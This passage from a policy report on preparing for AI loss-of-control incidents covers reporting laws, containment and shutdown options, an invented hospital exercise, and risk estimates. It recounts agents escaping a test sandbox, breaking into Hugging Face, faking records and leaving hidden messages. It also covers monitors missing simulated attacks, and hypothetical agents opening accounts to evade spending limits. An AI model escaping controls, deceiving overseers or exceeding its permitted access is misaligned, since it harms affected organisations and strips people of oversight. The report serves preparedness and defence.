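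The group also has to find out whether its monitor catches 90% of violations. It can test this by planting fake violations, such as a harmless login to a forbidden system, without telling the people on call. If they respond to 18 out of 20, the true rate could still be as low as about 70%. The test will also cover only the kinds of violations the testers thought of, and an agent may do something else.

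### Signs that nobody connects

An organisation can have all the evidence it needs and still not understand it, because different people hold different pieces. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' forbidden internet access in May, staff on call traced an alert to the benchmark in June, and other staff rebuilt the crashed package store in July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the break-in and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

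Each of these decisions may have been reasonable given what that team knew, even if the three signs together were a serious warning. Suppose the odds that agents have escaped start at 1 to 200, and that each sign is five times as likely after an escape as after an ordinary fault. A team that sees one sign should put the chance of an escape at only about 2%. Someone who sees all three should multiply the odds by 5 three times, to 125 to 200, or about 38%, again assuming that the signs are independent.

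This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The published timeline contains the alerts that turned out to matter, but OpenAI's staff presumably saw many others that didn't. Still, a company could require every team to log unexplained behaviour by agents in one place and have one person review all the entries about the same system together. At the hospital group, that person would see that saline stocks fell in the same week that the agent's orders began to cluster just under $5,000.

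### Duties to report

A company that hides or overlooks a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, leaves other organisations to discover the danger for themselves. Several governments now require AI developers to report incidents, but these governments disagree about what counts as an incident.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
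| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception by a model | Developers of the largest models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | Large developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
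| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Providers, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | First planned for August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, the most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm, and in the code also serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | The duty has applied since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
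| British plans | Not yet defined, but may include near misses | Undecided | Undecided | Under consideration |

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. They are:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
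- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law excludes only deception, and only in tests designed to bring it out. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking, and some of its agents faked records. A lawyer could therefore argue that the fourth category applied, but would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

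The law also allows members of the public to file reports, so Hugging Face could in principle have used the same channel. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. That summary will cover few incidents if ones like this stay below the threshold.

New York nearly adopted a wider rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request as an incident if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition closer to California's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

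The EU's code of practice fits the Hugging Face incident best. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one is injured. Examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The shortest deadline, two days, is for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days.

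Britain has announced less but may go further. The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) promises to look at how companies could identify and report near misses, possibly through changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government still has to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would do the reporting.

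California may soon change its threshold. Governor Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting in November, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would cover the summer's incidents. Her *ASSURE Act* (2026) proposes reporting deadlines of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. A draft federal law that has not been formally introduced could limit such efforts by overriding state rules on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

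A shorter reporting deadline helps only if someone has recognised the incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI stopped its tests more than seven weeks after the first forbidden access that its staff noticed. Nearly all of these reporting duties also fall on the companies that make AI systems, so a hospital group whose AI purchasing agent almost left it without saline would probably not have to tell anyone. Its contract with the supplier could require the group to report such events and the supplier to warn its other customers.

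### What aviation does with near misses

People in American aviation learned from an accident that near misses are valuable warnings. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

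The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976, NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings.

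A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it doesn't apply to pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may reflect more danger or more willingness to report. An AI regulator that received 40 near-miss reports one year and 80 the next would also have difficulty telling which had increased.

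### Why companies keep quiet

A company that discloses an incident may be sued over it. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The suit may well be justified, but other companies will have noticed that it followed a disclosure. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, had already predicted that voluntary sharing with the government would probably not be enough as companies came to have more to lose from transparency.

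A simple calculation shows how much a fine can do about this. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company D in lawsuits and lost customers. If the company hides it, there is a probability p that it comes out anyway, and the company then pays D plus a fine F. Looking only at money, hiding it is cheaper when

p × (D + F) < D

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). Suppose a company would lose $20 million if an incident became public, whether it reported the incident or was found out. With a $1 million fine for hiding the incident, reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. A $20 million fine would lower that threshold to 50%. Keeping the $1 million fine but protecting companies that report promptly, so that reporting costs them only $2 million, would lower it to about 10%.

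So protection from blame could do more than a much larger fine, at least on these invented figures. But too much protection removes a company's reason to prevent incidents. Aviation's limits suggest a compromise in which a regulator agrees not to fine a company for an accidental near miss that it reports within days, while victims such as Hugging Face keep their right to sue. The regulator would also have to penalise companies for failing to monitor their systems, since otherwise the easiest way to avoid reporting incidents would be not to look for them.

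Employees need protection as well, because they often notice problems first. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it doesn't protect outside evaluators and sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees agents leaving one another messages can't easily tell whether the agents might one day cause 50 deaths. The hospital group can set a much lower threshold for its own staff, for instance by promising not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within a day.

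The anonymity of aviation's incident reports will be harder to copy. There are so many pilots that a report about a missed altitude could come from any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a report about a thousand agents setting up their own message board wouldn't stay anonymous for long.

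## Responding to an incident and keeping essential services running

When an alert or a report arrives, the hospital group has to confirm what is happening, decide who is in command, contain the agent, keep essential services running, restore normal purchasing and investigate. Containment means stopping a system that has already exceeded its limits from acting further or spreading. These stages overlap because the wards need saline throughout the incident.

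A study by the research organisation RAND found governments badly prepared for even the early stages of a loss of control incident. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no shared criteria for recognising loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, and that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

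### Confirming what is happening

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have confirmed the whole July incident alone. Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was, and OpenAI did not know where the agents it was running had gone.

Uncertainty about the cause can also paralyse a government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) reports this finding from a two-hour exercise run four times, in which groups of 11 to 14 officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

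The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, so they also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. Four runs can't establish which response works best, but they give an idea of what experienced people find they lack.

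The hospital group can also act before it knows the cause. Suppose an hour's pause in purchasing costs $2,000 in staff time, and a runaway agent could spend $50,000 in that hour. Pausing is worthwhile if

chance that the alert is real × $50,000 > $2,000

which means a chance above 4%. With the monitor's medium threshold, 6.5% of alerts were real, so every alert justifies a pause. With the low threshold, only 0.9% were, so someone should look first.

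OpenAI has adopted a similar rule since the incident, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI already knew what that incident looked like. The rule also depends on staff judging the alert correctly, and the staff who let the tests continue after June's alert might have called it a false alarm under the new rule. Axios also reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

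### Deciding who commands

The purchasing manager can suspend her own agent, but she can't suspend the agents of other hospitals or order a data centre to close. The people who understand the system may also have no authority over the people it endangers. CNAS reported in 2025 that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

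A reasonable rule is that whoever is responsible for the people in danger takes command, and the company that built the system advises. For a saline shortage at several hospital groups, the health ministry would take command. The company shouldn't decide alone when to restart, because it loses money while its agents are off. The plan should include a deputy for each role and a way for everyone to communicate if the agent can read their e-mail.

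### Matching containment to the incident

Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. The first kind needs a response plan. Since no response plan can help with the second, he wants governments to act beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, even if still very costly. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from people. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that no software can bypass.

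This is a sensible way to spend money on safety, but it requires a list of every way control could become impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher thinks the list would require many experts and continual updating, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

For the costly cases, the right response depends on whether the incident is accidental or adversarial. Circuit breakers, which trip automatically at a preset threshold and are easy to reset, are suited to accidents. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. If the system is adversarial, the response should escalate, with people authorising increasingly severe steps and keeping each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

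| Class of response | After an accident | Against an adversarial system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: at most one facility | Automatic off switches, checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Regulators order shutdowns and split up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response |
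| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries shut systems down together | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Staff have to know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversarial system, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't explained how they would tell. OpenAI's agents show why this is difficult. They were only trying to pass a test, but they worked around obstacles as an adversary would. It is probably best to trip the circuit breaker first and require evidence of an accident before resetting it, because wrongly keeping a purchasing agent off for a day usually does less harm than restarting an adversarial one.

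Gruetzemacher also suggests that each class of measures becomes justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. Taken literally, this can mean waiting too long. Suppose the damage stands at $1 million and doubles every hour, and shutting down a network would cost $100 million. The damage reaches $100 million after about six and a half hours, and the next hour adds another $100 million. The rule can also justify a shutdown when damage has reached $1 billion but stopped growing, so a shutdown would be pointless. It is better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the further damage it would prevent, although in the first hour people can only guess how fast the damage will grow.

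### What a shutdown stops

Large AI systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The hospital group has several possible shutdowns to choose from, and the more thorough ones stop more things that people need:

| What to stop | Who can order it | What else stops | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Purchasing manager | Purchasing at six hospitals | Programs the agent has started elsewhere |
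| All its logins | IT department | Any software that shares those logins | Accounts it has opened with other companies |
| The model, for every customer | The company that supplies it | Purchasing at all those customers | Copies on other companies' machines |
| The data centre | Its operator, or a government with the legal power | Everything else there, perhaps including patient records | Copies in other data centres |

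Software for the second row already exists. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But blocking a credential only keeps the agent out of systems that check that credential.

Copies make containment much harder. If responders have a 95% chance of stopping each copy, and the chances are independent, they have only a 36% chance of stopping all 20 copies. With 100 copies, the chance falls to 0.6%. Any copy they miss can make more, so it may be better to act on all known copies at once than to start with the first one found. A company also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

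In 2024, CNAS proposed a more fundamental off switch, in which advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Whoever issued the licences would also gain great power over everyone else's computing.

### Drastic options against a rogue AI

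If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, stopping one data centre wouldn't be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might in theory take alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue system or remove it.

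None of the three options looks reliable. Nobody knows how much equipment the electromagnetic pulse would disable, but it could cripple the power supplies that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. One country couldn't easily shut down the internet because it has too many alternative routes, and an attempt would disrupt emergency services and the responders' own communications. The specialised AI tools don't exist yet and might themselves get out of control.

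Vermeer concludes that prevention and planning before a crisis are essential. His paper considers only an extreme case and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it doesn't show that all containment is hopeless. He thinks more limited measures would probably be better where responders can identify specific targets. Gruetzemacher thinks the AI tools would be more useful after containment, when responders have to find what is left of the system.

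### Keeping services going

A shutdown is easier to order if people can manage without the system for a while. Suppose the hospital group shuts down its purchasing agent and can't trust any order the agent has already placed. A temporary team needs one day to start work, and deliveries take three, so the first new saline arrives after four days. For the next ten days, the team can order only 60% of what the hospitals normally use. The group therefore needs

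4 days + 40% × 10 days = 8 days of saline

at the moment of shutdown. Its alert goes off at ten days' supply, which leaves a margin of two days if staff act immediately. If the temporary team can order only 40% of normal supplies, the margin disappears.

The group could keep more saline or more trained staff, but writing a short list of critical items for the team to order first would cost less. If saline is on the list and always arrives in full, the group needs only four days' supply. Paper forms and a printed list of suppliers' phone numbers would also help the team start on time.

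The same reasoning applies to a country. Players in the RAND exercises wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and in one exercise they pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Gruetzemacher argues that such resilience makes leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need to. He also expects it to deter a system planning to take control, because it makes success less certain. This deterrence depends on the system weighing its chances, as in Carlsmith's calculation.

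### Restoring and investigating

Once the agent has stopped, staff will want their normal systems back. But if they lift the restrictions before removing the cause, they restore the conditions that led to the incident, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its package store and resumed the tests.

Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage he calls threat neutralisation between containment and recovery. After an accident, this stage may only require switching off whatever let the agents coordinate. But an adversarial system might hide parts of itself on ordinary people's devices and wait for the restrictions to end. He suggests restarting systems in a safe mode first. For the purchasing agent, this could mean new logins, a $500 order limit and working with only one hospital for the first week.

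The investigation has to begin before anyone restores the system, because restoring it can destroy evidence, such as the messages OpenAI wiped when it rebuilt the store. The hospital group should copy its logs to a place the agent can't reach before anyone reinstalls anything.

Investigators may also need AI to read the logs, and the best-known models may not help. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. A response team should test its tools on old logs before an incident. It should also avoid relying solely on the model under investigation, which the outside team at OpenAI largely had to do.

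### A hypothetical exercise

The following scenario is invented. Like the players in RAND's exercise, the people in it have to act on incomplete information and learn more later.

The company that supplies the group's purchasing agent also supplies 60 other hospital groups, including nine in a neighbouring country, where the agents' data centre is. The company installs a new model overnight. During a cold week, each agent begins reserving saline before the others can, and some open extra accounts with the wholesaler to get around their order limits. The players, who know none of this at the start, represent the hospital group, the company, the wholesaler, the health ministry, the national cybersecurity agency and the neighbouring government.

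| Hour | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The group has less than ten days' saline, and the wholesaler has none to sell. | Whether to suspend the agent before they know the cause |
| 1 | The IT officer finds four accounts at the wholesaler that no employee opened. | Whom to call, and how, if the agent can read e-mail |
| 2 | The agent is off, but the four accounts keep placing orders. Three other groups report the same problem. | Who takes command |
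| 4 | The company can pause all 61 groups' agents, but 15 groups have nobody who can order by hand. | Whether to pause them all immediately |
| 6 | The data centre can cut the agents off in minutes, but it also hosts a region's ambulance dispatch. | Whether to ask for this, and what to tell the neighbouring government |
| 9 | All the agents are off. Two hospitals have saline for a day and a half, and others have three weeks' supply. | Who may move stock between groups, and which operations to postpone |
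| 14 | The company wants to reinstall everything and restart. | Who copies the logs, and what evidence is enough |
| 20 | An agent restarted at one hospital finds a note with a login to an extra account, and uses it. | Whether to stop every restart |

The earlier calculation supports suspending the agent at hour 0 unless the alert is very likely to be false. The decision at hour 4 is harder because a full pause would leave 15 groups unable to buy anything, while a delay would let their agents reserve more saline. The ministry could ask the wholesaler to refuse any saline order above a week's normal use and to freeze accounts opened that day. This would limit the agents while the 15 groups borrow staff. Cutting off the data centre at hour 6 would add little if the company's pause works, and could lead to deaths. The failure at hour 20 does little harm because only one hospital has restarted.

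The organisers of a practice exercise should time each decision and add ordinary problems, such as an outdated phone number or a deputy on holiday. If the participants take three hours to agree on who is in command, they have found a problem that a written plan would not have revealed.

### What governments have prepared

China has the most formal arrangements. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, the conference version of that paper, describes four phases in the Chinese system (prevention, warning, response and recovery) and reports that the concrete mechanisms for the first two were still under development for AI disasters.

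A Chinese standards committee followed in September 2025 with an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks their severity. The guide should help with ordinary failures of an AI service, but responding to escaped agents would require much more planning.

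In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator and two economic ministries issued guidelines for AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). They told developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision over what an agent does, AsiaOne reports. A duty to "improve" is hard to enforce without a target, such as a maximum time to stop an agent.

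Britain's measures of October 2026 are mostly plans. The Cabinet Office says it is working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. It will only "explore" stronger legal protection for hospitals and utilities against AI risks, including loss of control. So far, two pilots have used AI to help find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. This may make a break-in less likely, but the government would still need to decide who is in command during one.

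In October, the United States announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). In November, its members discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents and ways to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

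The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) normally works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks, but the government has left it out of public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle without CISA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, although a presidential order had just made the agency jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models.

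Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes a former White House cyber coordinator who says that CISA lacks "the bench strength" to advise on AI policy. The article also reports that some experts have questioned the agency's effectiveness. Even if both criticisms are right, somebody still has to know whom to call at 15 hospital groups in the fourth hour of an incident, and a group of advisers can't build those contacts during the emergency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give CISA the lead in protecting AI models and data centres, which would at least establish who is responsible for part of this work.

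Rehearsal is the weakest part in all three countries, as far as the public record shows. RAND's four runs included serving American officials, but the runs were research exercises and didn't test an official plan. The players thought the United States hadn't built the capabilities to make such a plan or carry it out.

### Telling other states

An agent can cross a border in seconds, and shutting it down can affect other countries just as quickly. In the hypothetical exercise, the neighbouring government needs to know that its hospitals may run out of saline and that someone may ask to close a data centre on its territory. It doesn't need to know the cause first. A first message could list the affected systems, what the sender is about to switch off, what the sender doesn't yet know, and a phone number that someone will answer all night.

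After Chernobyl, states agreed on a convention that obliges a country to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident could affect them. AI has no equivalent treaty. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't discuss international coordination, which he calls one of its most significant limitations because no country could manage a widely distributed incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty.

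In all four RAND exercises, players said they would need to cooperate with China against a rogue agent, and that it would help to have a private channel ready beforehand. The two governments planned to discuss AI in September 2026, but AsiaOne says the talks were to cover disputed policies and industry practices, which isn't the same as setting up an emergency line. That summer, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This was a smaller incident, but it was a natural occasion to send a message through that kind of channel.

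A government may keep quiet about an incident because disclosing it would reveal a weakness that a rival could exploit. But silence is also dangerous, because if China sees American networks shutting down and American forces on alert, it may conclude that an attack is coming. Telling China about the shutdown reveals less than explaining how the agents got in.

### Emergency powers

A government that can shut down AI systems and networks could use that power against a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign competitor by claiming the target is dangerous. Hackers could also try to take over the shutdown mechanism, since they would then not have to attack each system separately. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised concerns about civil rights and security when they considered building off switches into many connected products.

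The opposite danger is that nobody uses the power to shut down a network. Waiting is easier to defend, because an official can say the evidence was unclear, while a shutdown over a false alarm causes visible damage. The more drastic the only available measure is, the longer a sensible official will hesitate. Governments therefore also need smaller powers, such as an order that pauses one company's agents for a day.

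Time limits protect against abuse, but they conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule that a contained system should stay off until somebody has verified that it is safe. If an order expires after 24 hours, a dangerous agent might restart because a parliament was slow to meet. One solution is to keep a named agent off until an independent body approves its restart, with a right of appeal for its owner. Restrictions on everybody else, such as a network shutdown, would still end after 24 hours unless a court or parliament renewed them.

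## Choosing public policy when the risk is uncertain

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for AI accidents and which AI development to allow. They don't always have to settle the disagreement first, because many cheap measures are worth their cost even if the risk is low. Risk estimates matter much more for expensive measures, such as pausing AI development.

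### An estimate in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the steps happen by 2070.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
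| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
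| 6. That destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. Small changes to the inputs can move the estimate that much. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. A reader in 2026 who treats the first two steps as certain gets 9.9% without changing the others.

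The product is also wrong if the forecaster forgets that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose she thinks safe systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to build. If they are hard, she puts steps 3 to 5 at 70%, 90% and 70%. If they are easy, she puts them at 10%, 40% and 10%. Her averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying through the whole chain with them gives about 5%. But these steps tend to happen together or not at all, so she gets 11% if she works out the whole chain for each case and then averages the two results. Carlsmith made his own figures conditional, but this is hard to do by intuition.

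The number of steps can also affect the answer. Six steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and twelve give 28%. If someone splits every step in two but doesn't raise the probabilities to match, the danger looks smaller even though there is no new evidence. A chain like this also covers only one route to disaster, and leaves out people gradually handing over control to systems that do exactly what they are told.

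The probabilities for each step are probably more useful than their product, because they show where people disagree. For example, Thorstad's objections would mostly lower the probabilities for steps 3 to 5 and have little to do with the first two. Overall estimates are harder to compare. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That outcome is more specific than Carlsmith's and the period is much shorter, so the two estimates differ more than they appear to.

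### When a measure pays for itself

A government can turn the question round and ask how likely an accident would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by 30%. It pays if

chance of the accident > cost / (share of the risk removed × damage)

which here is $0.2 billion / (0.3 × $100 billion), or about 0.67%. An official who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 20% should both vote for the measure, so they needn't argue about which of them is right. They only have to agree that the chance is above 0.67%.

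The chance has to cover the same period as the cost. If the $200 million pays for ten years of protection, the break-even chance is 0.67% over the decade, or roughly 0.07% a year. It also changes a lot with the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.67% |
| The measure removes 10% of the risk instead of 30% | 2% |
| The accident would cost $10 billion | 6.7% |
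| The measure also delays useful products, at a cost of $5 billion | 17% |

The share of the risk removed is usually the least reliable estimate, because nobody has measured how much a safety rule reduces the chance of an accident that has never happened. If the measure has a 50% chance of doing nothing, the break-even chance doubles to 1.3%.

Suppose a one-year pause costs $500 billion in lost benefits and removes 90% of the risk. If the risk is a $100 billion accident, the pause costs more than it saves even if the accident would be certain without it, because it saves at most $90 billion. If the potential loss is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, the pause breaks even when the chance of that loss is 0.56%. The case for a pause therefore depends on extreme outcomes, which are the hardest to quantify.

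### Extreme and irreversible losses

There is no agreed dollar value for the permanent loss of human control, and an analyst who sets it high enough can justify almost anything. Suppose she values the loss at $10 quadrillion and thinks a $200 million programme lowers its chance by one in ten million. The expected benefit is $1 billion, five times the programme's cost. If the true reduction is one in ten billion, the expected benefit is $1 million, far less than the cost, and no evidence could distinguish between those two probabilities.

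This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but not to dismiss estimates like Carlsmith's. A chance of 5%, or even 1%, is large by the standards of public safety, and it would matter even if the potential loss were not astronomical.

Irreversible losses raise a different problem, because a government that makes one can't learn from it and try again. Suppose a new kind of AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing $100 billion in benefits, and a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of $300 billion. If the government allows it immediately, the expected gain is

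0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $300 billion = $20 billion

The expected gain is positive, so the simple calculation supports going ahead. But if waiting a year would cost $10 billion and reveal whether the system is safe, the government could wait and allow the system only if it is safe. The expected gain would then rise to $70 billion.

If people could instead shut the system down quickly and limit the loss to $20 billion, allowing it immediately would be worth $76 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. Better shutdown and recovery plans therefore weaken the case for delay.

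This calculation holds only if the government learns something during the year. If it doesn't, it faces the same choice again with $10 billion less. Delay can also have irreversible effects, if a rival gains a lasting lead or a new agency keeps powers it was supposed to hold for a year. A rule of always avoiding the worst case doesn't help much, because the worst case is terrible whether or not the government acts.

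### A ban or a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Outside Congress, Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #83* (2026) that a movement called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

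The case for a ban is strongest if the loss would be permanent and any company that waited alone would fall behind. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1. A law that makes both slow down lets each gain 3.

The companies' behaviour fits this account fairly well. Scribner writes that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Both also said they had halted some development over safety concerns, but they resumed once they had new safeguards.

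The main objection is that an American law doesn't bind China. If the United States pauses and China doesn't, the United States accepts the drawbacks of the pause and still faces the danger, perhaps a little later. Defenders can reply that a government would have no reason to want to win the race if it were convinced that the winner would lose control of its own system. But it would be hard to convince two rival governments of that.

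The law would also need a workable definition. A broad list of precursor traits could ban useful systems that already exist, as the title of Reason's article alleges, and developers could design around a narrow one. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much human direction is enough to keep work outside the ban, because AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

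### Binding tests and limits

Britain and Microsoft want development to continue within limits. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
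- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
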